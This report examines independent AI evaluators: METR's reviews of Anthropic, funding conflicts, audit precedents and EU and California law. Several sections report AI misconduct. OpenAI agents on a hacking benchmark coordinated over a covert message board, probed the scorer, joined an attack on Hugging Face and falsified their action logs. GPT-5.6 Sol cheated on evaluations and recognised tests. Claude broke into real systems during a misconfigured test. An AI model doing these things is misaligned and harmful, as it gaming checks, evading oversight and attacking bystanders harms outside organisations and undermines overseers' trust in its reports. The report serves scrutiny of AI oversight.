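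An earlier review had a similar effect. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) lists three significant problems and nine minor ones, down from six and 17 in a previous draft, largely because Anthropic revised its report in the meantime. Anthropic also agreed to tell readers what kind of information some of the redactions covered. In March 2026, METR (2026) again reviewed two versions of an Anthropic report, this one on sabotage by Opus 4.6, and expected the company to update the public version to match the revised one. These reviews have improved Anthropic's risk reports, but none led METR to reject the company's overall conclusion, so they do not show how Anthropic would respond to a rejection.

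### How fast Anthropic's research is speeding up

Anthropic published its next risk report in August 2026. According to a blogger's summary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company raised its risk rating for misaligned models from "very low" to "low". It kept its rating for automated research at "low", but with less confidence, because its best task-based tests were no longer informative.

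METR reviewed the two topics with very different amounts of evidence. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and they called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but made no redactions. For automated research, METR also had extensive non-public data, and its conclusion was less reassuring. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

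That review came out on 5 November together with METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which followed an 11-week investigation. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) reports that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models, including unreleased ones, had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR ruled out faster growth in computing power for training as the cause and attributed most of the acceleration to AI itself.

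Employees who used the best internal model thought, on average, that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR's criticism of the 16-person survey applies here too, because these figures come from informal polls and interviews. A twelvefold gain in productivity is also hard to reconcile with a twofold gain in progress, although a shortage of computing power for experiments could explain part of the difference.

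Anthropic had already told the public that its work was speeding up. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that six weeks earlier the company had published an estimate of a speedup of at least 1.5 times. METR added an independent estimate and results from models that outsiders could not see. Without those models, Mowshowitz writes, one could still argue that the overall pace had not changed. He also quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra, who thought Anthropic appeared to have crossed the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" in its own safety policy.

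METR could state its main conclusions freely, but outsiders cannot check most of its findings because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, according to METR, so readers have to trust its judgement as well as its honesty. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to verify. He said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but that the details could show other developers how to go faster (quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026)). His concern is reasonable, but a second evaluator with the same access could test METR's interpretation without giving rivals those details.

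McCandlish also promised new safety and security measures within weeks. On 30 November Anthropic announced that it was delaying its next training run. METR's findings may have contributed to that decision, but Amodei had been calling for a slower pace since September, and nobody has said that Anthropic would have acted differently without the findings.

Reviews of this kind also arrive late. METR's May review did not apply to Claude Mythos Preview, a stronger model Anthropic already had. By the time METR published its view of the July models in November, Anthropic had finished training at least two more. Anthropic's management could presumably speed up these reviews by sharing drafts earlier. Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate group that helps choose its board, also has the power to request an external review of the August report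 but had not done so.

### The investigation of the Hugging Face attack

Investigating an accident teaches an evaluator different things than reviewing a risk report, because the agents have already acted. On 29 July 2026, just over two weeks after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI agreed to let outsiders investigate. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR did the work with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research. OpenAI chose the dates they could cover and agreed with them on seven questions, including one it had added itself. METR took no fee but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

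*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) explains how a hacking test turned into a real attack. OpenAI had set tens of thousands of agents to work on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must break into a program through a specified flaw and retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves it got in. The benchmark's designers estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the target programs cannot be broken into that way. Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat, and some found they could leave each other messages in a shared store of software packages.

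Roughly 1,200 agents used this message board, posting more than 70,000 messages and files. Within hours they had worked out how to generate the flags without breaking into anything. They did not submit them because they believed an automated scorer would check the record of their actions and reject any flag obtained improperly. Hundreds of agents therefore tried to learn how the scorer worked, and around 700 joined the attack that breached Hugging Face's servers, mainly to look for clues. As far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI had never implemented that check.

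The agents also learned to falsify their own records. In about 7 per cent of the transcripts, the investigators found that an agent had appeared to run one command while running something else. All the cases they found were small trials, but they are worrying for anyone who relies on such logs to supervise agents. About 95 per cent of the agents in the attack were copies of an unreleased research model, and the rest were GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available.

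The investigators first worked from about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of intrusion. These could show how the intruders behaved but not how many agents held back. On their last visit, the investigators obtained a fuller set of 1,196 transcripts from agents that had used the message board. They could then report that more than 90 per cent of the 533 agents active on the board before the attack quickly joined in. OpenAI drew on their work for its own report, though it was still investigating at the time and might have reached the same findings alone.

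The investigators could question OpenAI's researchers and spoke to nine in some depth. They could not search the company's systems themselves or run the research model, which OpenAI had deactivated. AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation, analysed most of the transcripts. Wijk and colleagues noticed that GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and they could not rule out that it had misled them.

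The agreement excluded the most important questions, which remain open: how training produced this behaviour, whether it was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and whether OpenAI's safeguards and planned repairs were adequate. It also excluded two related problems that OpenAI has disclosed. Agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May, and they continued to compromise OpenAI's own systems after 13 July.

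The day before it reached the agreement, METR had proposed a much broader kind of investigation that it thought could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder. Its team had six days at OpenAI. The public now has a good account of what the agents did, which METR's president presented to the US Senate in September. A regulator deciding whether OpenAI may safely run such agents again would mostly need answers to questions that the agreement did not cover.

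### Tests that no longer give a clear answer

The tests are becoming less reliable, which would be a problem even for an evaluator with unlimited access. METR usually measures a model's ability by its time horizon, which is the length of task, in hours of a skilled person's work, that the model completes half the time. When METR tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol this way in June 2026, it found that the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same set-up. In one task, for example, the model extracted hidden code that contained the expected answer.

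The result depended almost entirely on how METR scored the cheating.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95 per cent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure, METR's standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range the tasks can reliably measure |

None of these methods is obviously right. Scoring a cheating attempt as a fail is correct if the model could not do the task, but it understates the model's ability if the model could have done the task and took a shortcut because it was easier. Leaving these attempts out removes all the data for several of the longest tasks, which matter most for a strong model. The resulting interval extends to 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work.

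METR considered none of the three figures robust. It still judged that the model could not fully automate AI research, relying partly on the long-term trend and partly on benchmark scores that OpenAI had supplied. The evaluation was therefore not fully independent on the question where independence would have been most useful.

Evaluators can write harder tests, but models quickly improve on them. In MirrorCode, a benchmark that METR built with the research group Epoch, agents must recreate complex programs without seeing the original code. By June, agents could complete some versions that would take a person weeks. When tests like these become too easy to be informative, the remaining evidence is mostly opinion surveys, such as Anthropic's, and records of how people use the models.

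Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason about being in an evaluation. Dan Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, warned that "we are losing the ability to evaluate them" in situations where models believe nobody is watching (quoted by NPR). If models do behave differently in tests, good behaviour there is weak evidence of good behaviour elsewhere, which makes accidents informative. The agents that attacked Hugging Face knew they were taking a hacking test, but nobody had designed the test to find out whether they would attack a bystander.

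Test results may not carry over to real use even if the model does not detect that it is being tested. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very difficult to learn much from a test beyond the setting in which it took place. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluation at Stanford University, said that each step from a single model to a full product to a group of interacting agents adds sources of variation. A test of one agent would be very unlikely to have predicted how 1,200 agents used a message board. Mallen does think there is strong evidence that current models do not cheat to pursue long-term goals of their own.

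Short testing periods make these problems worse. OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio five business days to test GPT-6 Astra before release, but SecureBio got four and cut down its assessment to fit. Evaluators suggest in their own minimum standard that 20 business days are often necessary.

GPT-5.6 Sol cheated and concealed mistakes fairly openly, and OpenAI noticed and told METR. This reassured METR that OpenAI would probably notice worse behaviour too. But if the next model cheats less, that will be harder to interpret, because the model may be more honest or training may have taught it to avoid being caught. METR says that testing a model shortly before release can't settle which explanation is right, because that requires the company's training and monitoring records.

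## Who pays evaluators and who holds them to account

To find out why a model has stopped cheating, an evaluator needs records that only the developer has. The developer decides which evaluators see those records, can choose a different evaluator next time, and sometimes pays for the evaluation. Critics doubt that evaluators can stay independent under these conditions, even without bribes. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC (2026) that an auditor has to wonder "Is my business going to dry up?" after publishing something unflattering.

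### How developers can influence their evaluators

Fees are the most obvious source of influence. Anthropic pays Accenture directly for the embedded evaluators from Faculty, Accenture's AI business. CNBC reports that Anthropic cited the urgency of the work and said that long-term funding should come from pooled or government sources. Accenture has a separate deal to promote Anthropic's tools to businesses, as NPR points out, and the two companies' press releases did not address the possible conflict. Accenture could therefore lose that deal as well as its evaluation fees if it published a harsh report.

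METR refuses payment from AI companies but uses a great deal of their computing free of charge. In a March 2026 theft, someone with a stolen METR key used about $600,000 worth of a developer's models in three weeks. METR was slow to notice, partly because its own usage was so heavy and it never received a bill. According to NPR, METR has acknowledged that free computing and access to unreleased models give it a reason to maintain "a cordial relationship with AI companies". With enough donations, METR could pay the list price for public models, but it would still depend on developers for access to unreleased ones.

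The hope of being invited back can influence even an evaluator that takes no money. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator, says evaluators have told her, "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in" (quoted in Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*). Her account is second-hand, but METR and Redwood Research have admitted something similar about their report on the Hugging Face attack.

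Evaluators can also be tied to developers through shares. Koivula and Tlaie (2025) report in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* that people who leave an AI company often hold equity they cannot sell for some time. If they become evaluators, their savings may depend on what they write about their former employer. Developers can also own part of an evaluator. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and Goodfire now has an assessment agreement with OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival. Joe Bak-Coleman (2026) notes in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that it is unclear from the public announcements whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire.

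Evaluators and developers hire from the same small pool of people. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the British safety consultancy Adelard, told NPR that anyone with the right expertise has probably had some contact with the companies. METR has disclosed that it shares a research centre with some AI company staff, and that several people on one project had close personal relationships with company employees.

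A job an evaluator hopes to get may affect their judgement more than one they have left. Brundage and colleagues recommend cooling-off periods for people moving between developers and evaluators in either direction. But some engineers would refuse to spend a year or two as evaluators if they could not go back to a developer immediately afterwards.

### What different funders leave unsolved

Evaluators can get their money from somebody other than the company they evaluate, but every funder has interests of its own.

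| Who pays | Example | Bias that remains |
|---|---|---|
| The developer under evaluation | Anthropic pays Accenture for Faculty's work | Leniency towards a client that can cancel the contract |
| Investors | Vals AI announced a $40 million funding round in August 2026 | Preference for tests that customers will buy |
| Foundations and individual donors | METR raised about $71 million in commitments in six months | Attention to the risks that donors care about |
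| Governments | METR has a small contract with the EU AI Office | Reluctance to embarrass the government |
| A pooled levy on developers | Proposed at 0.05 per cent of capital spending on general-purpose AI | Influence of the contributors over the fund |
| Insurers | Proposed discounts for developers that pass an assessment | Neglect of losses the policy does not cover |

METR has become stricter about donations as it has grown. Its founder, Beth Barnes, once described a policy that allowed gifts from employees of AI companies, as long as the donors were not senior decision-makers and their gifts made up less than half of the funding. METR now says it cannot accept donations made or directed by any employee of a frontier developer. Its supporters include the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation and Schmidt Sciences.

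The $71 million in commitments that METR announced in August is about seven times CAISI's annual budget. METR received $13.6 million in contributions in 2024, according to CNBC, and has fewer than 50 full-time staff. At $500,000 per person per year, the new commitments would pay for 50 staff for almost three years. METR could therefore offend any developer without endangering its finances, though it might lose the chance to test that developer's next model.

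Most evaluators that rely on donations have less secure funding. When Open Philanthropy, a large American funder, invited proposals for evaluation work in early 2025, it expected to make grants of $200,000 to $5 million lasting six months to two years. An evaluator on a grant of that length may have to start looking for the next one before it has followed a developer through more than a few models.

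Other evaluators depend heavily on one donor. Epoch AI, the research group that built the MirrorCode benchmark with METR, lists more than $34 million in grants since March 2025 from Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. Most of Coefficient Giving's money comes from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, who were early investors in Anthropic.

Bak-Coleman (2026) discusses such connections in an earlier essay, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*. He argues that the same billionaires invest in AI companies and fund the charities that support evaluators, and that staff move between the companies, charities and evaluators. He asks how people would feel about an environmental inspector with similar links to BP and Shell. He acknowledges that some donors have moved their shares into charitable vehicles and some former employees have sold theirs, but he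 thinks the structure still gives the public reason for doubt.

His argument about appearances is stronger than his argument about bias, since he does not identify a finding that a donor softened. Many of these donors paid for work on AI risk because they feared the technology, so their funding could just as easily make evaluators too alarmed, and could also lead them to study catastrophes more than everyday harms such as discrimination. Still, appearances matter under METR's own conflict-of-interest policy, whose test is whether an outsider who knew all the facts would have "materially less trust in the assessment".

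Commercial evaluators need customers. Vals AI, which tests how well models do tasks in particular industries, grew from eight employees to about 30 in 2026. A bank choosing a model will pay for that kind of test. But it has less reason to pay for a test of whether the model could help start an epidemic, because most of the benefit would go to other people.

### A common fund, or insurance

Koivula and Tlaie propose that developers pay into a common fund, which would choose and pay the assessors. A levy of 0.05 per cent of 2025 capital spending on general-purpose AI would have raised between $10 million and $50 million from each leading company, roughly what large listed companies pay their financial auditors. An independent non-profit would run the fund, and assessors would have to stop working with a company after a set period.

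Capital spending may be the wrong basis for the levy. A developer that rents computing power from a cloud company builds few data centres, so it would pay less than a rival that builds them. The companies could also weaken the fund by threatening to leave, unless a law required them to contribute.

An experiment in India suggests that pooled payment can work. Factories in Gujarat had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution, and the auditors routinely reported emissions just below the legal limit. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013) describes how Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan changed the rules for a randomly selected group of factories. They assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool, and had other people repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were about 80 per cent less likely to report falsely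 that a factory complied, and the factories then cut their pollution.

The researchers changed several things at once, so the experiment doesn't show how much the pool contributed on its own. It is also easier to re-measure a chimney's emissions than to reassess an AI model's intentions. Gujarat's factories had to let the auditors in, but an AI developer could refuse access to evaluators even if a fund had plenty of money to pay them.

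Insurance can also give an outsider a reason to look for faults. Koivula and Tlaie recall that German business owners set up an inspection association after a steam boiler exploded at a brewery in 1865. It grew into the TÜV organisations, which now inspect cars and medical devices. An insurer that must pay for accidents wants to find faults before they cause one, and could charge AI developers less if they passed a credible assessment.

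An insurer has an incentive to prevent losses only up to the policy limit. If the limit is $500 million, the insurer pays the same for a $500 million disaster as for a $500 billion one. Koivula and Tlaie accept that AI's worst risks are harder to insure than car accidents, and want laws that clarify who is liable.

### Enron and the inspection of auditors

Companies have paid their own financial auditors for generations. The best-known failure of that system is Enron, an energy company that hid debts in partnerships. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, earned about $25 million for auditing Enron in 2000 and another $27 million for consulting and other services. Koivula and Tlaie write that Andersen ignored signs of fraud because it did not want to upset a valuable client.

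Enron went bankrupt in December 2001. The following June, a jury convicted Andersen of obstructing justice after its staff shredded documents. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, but by then the firm had lost its clients.

Andersen, Enron's auditor, had a strong reason to protect its reputation, since it employed about 85,000 people and no single client was worth the risk of losing all the others. But the partners who dealt with Enron owed much of their own standing to that client. Similarly, an AI evaluator's staff may not act to protect its reputation if the people who manage the relationship with a developer also edit the report.

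The big accounting firms also reviewed each other's work. Deloitte & Touche gave Andersen a clean review at around the time Enron collapsed.

In 2002 Congress replaced most of this self-regulation with the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). It is a private non-profit, but the Securities and Exchange Commission appoints its members and must approve its rules and budget. The board inspects the largest audit firms every year and smaller ones at least every three years, and it can fine them or bar them from auditing listed companies. A levy on listed companies pays for most of the board's work.

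Congress let companies keep paying their auditors, but it banned auditors from selling many kinds of consulting to the same client and gave independent directors the job of hiring the auditor. The partner in charge of an audit must also step aside after five years. By these standards, Accenture's two relationships with Anthropic would need close examination.

There is reasonable evidence that the inspections improved audits. *Public Oversight and Reporting Credibility* (Brandon Gipper, Christian Leuz and Mark Maffett, 2020) found that share prices reacted more strongly to companies' earnings announcements after inspections of their auditors began, which suggests that investors trusted the figures more. *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?* (Phillip Lamoreaux, 2016) looked at foreign auditors of companies listed in the United States and compared those in countries that admitted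 the board's inspectors with those in countries that kept them out. The auditors open to inspection warned more often that a client might fail and reported more weaknesses in clients' financial controls. The two groups of countries may differ in other ways, but the result fits the theory that auditors take more care when somebody may check their work.

The board's inspectors still found serious deficiencies in about 46 per cent of the audits they examined in 2023 and 39 per cent in 2024, although they deliberately pick risky audits, so the average audit is probably better. The board has also had trouble with staff moving to the firms it inspects. KPMG, one of the largest firms, hired several of the board's staff and obtained confidential lists of the audits that inspectors planned to examine. KPMG paid $50 million in 2019 to settle the resulting case and a related one about cheating on exams.

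Brundage and colleagues propose a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI, a non-profit that could withdraw an evaluator's accreditation. The government would have final approval of the non-profit's standards. Its inspectors could read the evidence behind a redacted report, which the public cannot do. They could check, for instance, whether METR had interpreted Anthropic's confidential data sensibly when it estimated how fast the company's research was speeding up.

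The power to withdraw accreditation would have little effect by itself. A listed American company must have an audit from a registered firm, so a firm that the PCAOB bars loses that business. An AI developer without such an obligation could keep using an evaluator that had lost its accreditation. The AI body's inspectors would also have less to judge evaluators by at first. Accountants have detailed rules about what a good audit includes, and companies have to restate accounts that turn out to be wrong. AI evaluators are still working out what counts as an adequate test.

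### The AI Evaluator Forum

For now, the evaluators are trying to set standards for themselves. In December 2025 they launched the AI Evaluator Forum at an event in San Diego. Transluce's *AI Evaluator Forum* advertised the event as the start of a network of evaluators "working in the public interest". By November 2026 the forum had twelve member organisations, including METR, Transluce, the standards group Guidelight and the digital rights group Center for Democracy and Technology. Conrad Stosz of Transluce chairs it.

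The forum's standard, AEF-1, sets "minimum operating conditions" for an independent evaluation. The developer must not have "organizational or financial control" over the evaluator. The evaluator must disclose potential conflicts of interest, including any stake that the developer or one of its competitors holds in it. A checklist at the end includes the question of whether anyone on the evaluation also works for the developer or a direct competitor. *Audit Cards* (2025) had similarly proposed that evaluators report how they were selected, their conflicts of interest and how they were paid.

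Bak-Coleman finds large gaps in AEF-1. The employment question covers only evaluators who work for the developer at the time, so someone who left the developer a month earlier, or is waiting for a job offer from it, could still answer no. Scientific journals usually ask about the recent past as well. *PNAS*, for example, asks authors to declare competing interests from the previous 48 months. The checklist also has no specific question that would reveal whether an evaluator's sister owns shares in the developer or a donor has money in it.

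Bak-Coleman reports that someone who worked on METR's November assessment of Anthropic was in talks with the company about a job, while the checklist recorded that nobody worked for both organizations. He cites METR's own disclosures for this, so METR did not hide the conflict. But another evaluator could have answered the checklist accurately without disclosing such talks.

Evaluators voluntarily report their own compliance with AEF-1 by filling in and publishing a checklist, and readers judge the answers. SecureBio used its checklist to report how little time it had to test GPT-6 Astra. The standard can therefore help make bad terms public, but it did not get SecureBio more time.

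Disclosing a conflict of interest can also backfire. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore asked volunteers to guess how much money was in a jar of coins, with help from advisers who had seen it more closely. Some advisers earned more if the guess was too high. When they had to disclose this, they exaggerated more, and the volunteers did not discount the advice enough. Professional evaluators may behave better than paid volunteers, but the experiment is a reason to remove serious conflicts where possible rather than just disclose them.

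The AI Evaluator Forum went further in the letter on embedded evaluators that more than 200 researchers and evaluators signed in September 2026. The forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) calls for developers to use several evaluators, let them report disagreements, and let them speak directly to the company's board. It also calls for redactions to be limited in time as well as in subject.

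Under the letter's conditions, an embedded evaluator should have no "other significant commercial business" with frontier developers. Accenture would struggle to meet that condition. The letter allows developers to pay for evaluations, as long as the payment does not depend on the findings. It also calls for funding that would continue after an unflattering report, but does not specify who should provide it.

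The signatories include the heads of several evaluation organisations, who have an interest in better terms for evaluators. Others are university researchers, such as Stuart Russell and Arvind Narayanan, and a former chief AI officer of the US National Security Agency.

The signatories want conditions like these to be "standardized, codified, and enforced". The forum's members could begin by refusing any contract that does not meet them. Developers could still hire consulting firms outside the forum, so refusing would work better if the law required developers to use accredited evaluators. California has created a registry of AI auditors, but registration does not make an auditor independent. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that a badly designed system could protect AI companies more than people.

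### When the evaluator makes the mistake

Evaluators can harm people who have nothing to do with AI development. In 2026, misconfigured tests involving the evaluator Irregular allowed models from several developers to enter real companies' systems. In July, Anthropic disclosed the results of searching 141,006 of its own test runs. Willison (2026), a software developer's blog, quotes the main findings that six runs had led to three incidents and that four of the six affected the same organisation.

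Anthropic's instructions told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but it did have access because of what Anthropic called a misunderstanding with its evaluation partner. Claude came across real systems, took them for part of the exercise and broke into them. Only six of 141,006 runs were affected, but checking that a test environment is closed off is one of the most basic precautions in this kind of work.

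It is unclear who would be liable. A contract between a developer and an evaluator may settle which bears the cost, but the organisations whose systems Claude entered did not sign it. They could try to sue either company for negligence. Criminal hacking laws usually apply to people who enter a system deliberately, and neither company seems to have intended this. If the evaluator, the developer and the victim are in three countries, a court might first have to decide whether it can hear the case.

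Anthropic's figures come from its own investigation of its records. No accident board for AI has the standing authority to question both the developer and the evaluator, wherever they are based. The developer and evaluator also share an interest in describing an accident as a misunderstanding. The UK AI Security Institute had a similar accident that July, but it is part of a government department, so it at least answers to ministers and Parliament.

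METR said in August that an initial scan of its own evaluations had found no evidence of agents hacking outsiders. It also reported two security failures, which METR (2026) considered near misses. In March, a thief obtained a key for using public models through a small application that a researcher had put online with a flaw that left it open to the public for several days. The researcher had no access to sensitive material. A month earlier, METR (2026) had described its security controls, which include strict logins and approved devices, but the application ran on a personal server outside METR's own systems.

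In May, attackers who apparently wanted access to frontier models probed METR's public websites. During the same period, METR had accidentally left some unpublished test data accessible, including a few sensitive records that should not have been in the database. An outside security researcher found the weakness and reported it to METR, which paid a reward. METR found no sign that the attackers had used the weakness.

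METR investigated both incidents with a security firm it hires. After the March theft, it told the developer whose model credits the thief had used. It published a post about the incidents on 31 August, more than five months after the theft began. The post does not mention reporting either incident to a public authority. Several AI companies saw it before publication, and METR made minor wording changes in response.

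METR was more open than many companies are after a theft. But its partners learned of the problem first, and foreign governments that rely on its reports had to wait for the public version. An accreditation body could require evaluators to notify it of such problems within days, and could send its own investigators.

Evaluators also worry that the companies they criticise will sue them. Brundage and colleagues recommend legal protection for auditors who act in good faith and follow accepted practice, as long as the protection leaves no gap in liability. Such a law could protect METR from a developer's lawsuit over an unwelcome finding and still allow a hospital to claim damages if a careless test shut down its computers.

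METR answers to several groups. Its board can replace its managers, and its donors receive reports, such as one on its work from March to June 2026. As an American charity, it must also file a public financial return each year. None of these arrangements gives a person in Kenya or South Korea a way to complain about a poor evaluation of a model they use.

### Who checks the industry forums

Six companies pay for the Frontier Model Forum and sit on its board. It publishes a yearly letter from its executive director and occasional progress reports, according to its list of publications. Like METR, it has to file a public tax return. Competition authorities can investigate it if they suspect collusion, but they would have no reason to check whether its safety advice is sound.

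A security failure at the Forum could be worse than METR's. Its members exchange collections of jailbreaks, and anyone who stole a collection might be able to attack several companies' models. The members would have good reasons to keep the details of a theft quiet while they repaired the damage. Users in other countries would learn that they had been at risk only if a company chose to disclose it or local law required it to.

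The Frontier Model Forum also helps to pay for evaluation through its AI Safety Fund, which chose its latest projects from over 100 proposals, according to the Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. The Meridian Institute, an outside organisation, managed the fund at first. Koivula and Tlaie see that arrangement as a precedent for their levy, and suggest that the Forum bring the first contributors together while an independent non-profit controls the money. This division would be sensible as long as the companies could not dismiss the people who choose the assessors.

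The standards body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning would have more influence over evaluators, because it would accredit them. To keep its accreditation, an evaluator would have to satisfy a body founded by three of the companies it might need to criticise. Even before the Enron scandal, American accountants got their licences from the states rather than from the companies they audited.

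## How laws and regulators use private evaluations

State licensing made American accountants answerable to the states as well as to their clients. Legislators have begun to build something similar for AI evaluators. Laws in the European Union, California and Illinois now provide for outside evaluators, and six American companies have promised the White House that they will use them. But the obligations on developers differ widely. Illinois will be able to fine a large developer that fails to get an audit, while California is setting up a system to approve auditors without requiring anyone to hire them.

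### The European Union's act and code

The AI Act reserves its heaviest duties for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning those capable enough to do serious damage across the EU. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations poses systemic risk, and the Commission can designate others. Under Article 55, the companies behind these models must evaluate them with up-to-date methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave. The companies must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents to the AI Office, and protect the models against theft and attack.

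A company could carry out all four duties without outside help. The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, contains the firmer commitment to independent evaluators. Companies that sign the code can use it to show that they comply with the Act, while others must show this in some other way. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the whole code. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

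In the Safety and Security chapter, signatories promise that qualified independent evaluators will test their models for systemic risks, in addition to the company's own tests. There are two exceptions:

- The company can show that the model is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one whose risks it already understands well.
- The company cannot find a qualified evaluator despite starting its search early, for example with a public call open for 20 business days. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

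The first exception saves developers from commissioning a full set of outside tests for every minor update, but developers make the comparison themselves. The second could reward developers for offering evaluators bad terms. If a developer offers a few days' access and no right to publish, the best evaluators may all decline, and the developer can then report that it looked for evaluators and found none. In its model report to the AI Office, it would still have to justify the absence of outside evaluators.

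Under the code, evaluators should also have enough computing power for long and repeated tests, help from engineers, and information about the model and its training. Depending on the risk, they may need to see the model's internal states or use a version with few safeguards. The company may not store or analyse the evaluators' test runs without their permission, which should make it harder to prepare a model for the questions it will face.

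OpenAI, which signed the code, gave SecureBio far less time with GPT-6 Astra than the code's 20 business days. This doesn't prove that OpenAI broke the code, because the code gives that period only as an example and other evaluators may have had longer. But the AI Office can now ask a company to explain this sort of discrepancy.

Other provisions protect evaluators after a model's release. Signatories promise to give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access, and not to retaliate against those who test in good faith and follow the company's published rules for disclosing vulnerabilities. Those rules may normally delay publication by no more than 30 business days. The model report includes any available reports by outside evaluators, as far as confidentiality allows, and the evaluators decide whether to publish their findings. Under its current terms with Anthropic, SecureBio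 needs the company's approval to publish. This is hard to reconcile with the spirit of that last provision, although a review of a risk report is not the same as a model evaluation under the code.

### Experts appointed by the Commission

Under the code, the developer still picks the evaluator, but Article 92 of the Act lets the Commission appoint outside experts itself. The AI Office can evaluate a model if a company's documents do not show whether the company has complied, or if the Office wants to investigate a systemic risk. A scientific panel of independent experts can prompt such an investigation by sending the Office an alert. The Commission can request access to the model through a programming interface or by other means, including source code.

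A company that refuses access risks a fine. If the evaluation raises serious and well-founded concern about a systemic risk, the Commission can require the company to reduce the risk, and it can restrict, withdraw or recall the model in Europe. Unlike with METR's evaluations at Anthropic and OpenAI, the company cannot end an appointed evaluator's work by withdrawing its consent, and an authority can act on the result.

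The experts must be independent of every provider of AI systems or general-purpose models. If the Commission applied that condition strictly, it could exclude many evaluators. SecureBio licenses its tests to frontier developers, METR uses large amounts of free computing power from them, and Apollo Research sells products to companies that use AI. Under a looser reading, the Commission could use the most knowledgeable people, provided they had no stake in the model being evaluated. The Act leaves the procedure for selecting experts to separate rules.

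These powers took effect on 2 August 2026, and companies with models on the market before August 2025 have another year to make those models comply. It is too early to know whether the Commission will use outside experts often. The Act applies mainly to models that companies place on the European market. A research model that a company uses only internally, like most of the agents in the Hugging Face attack, may fall outside the Commission's powers until the company builds a product on it.

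### California's approved auditors

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and disclose how much outside evaluators were involved in assessing their models. A developer that used none can simply report that. Two laws enacted in September 2026 aim to create a supply of trustworthy auditors, but neither requires developers to use them.

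California's SB 813 instructs the state's Government Operations Agency to set criteria by 1 January 2028 for "independent verification organizations" (IVOs), which are auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. According to the legal text in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), the agency must consider whether an applicant has enough technical expertise and is free of the assessed company's control. An IVO may take money from that company at market rates, as long as the payment does not depend on the result. The agency must also write procedures for suspending an IVO, for which possible grounds include misleading reports, conflicts of interest and lapses in cybersecurity.

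Each IVO must report every year to the agency and the legislature on its methods and on any changes in its governance or funding that affect its independence. The report does not have to include what the IVO found at any company, so the public may learn nothing about whether a particular model is dangerous.

Earlier drafts of SB 813 would have given private bodies far more power. In one, the attorney general would have approved organisations to certify AI models, and developers could have used a certificate as a defence in injury lawsuits. A later draft reduced this to a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care. Under the enacted law, an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm. This change matters to anyone a model injures, because under the certificate defence they could have lost their case through a private evaluator's mistake.

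Legislators also dropped a proposed state commission from the bill. In the version described by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the commission would have written two sets of standards for auditors to apply, one for legal minimums and a more demanding one for emerging best practice. The Government Operations Agency must now do this with help from working groups, which must include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies.

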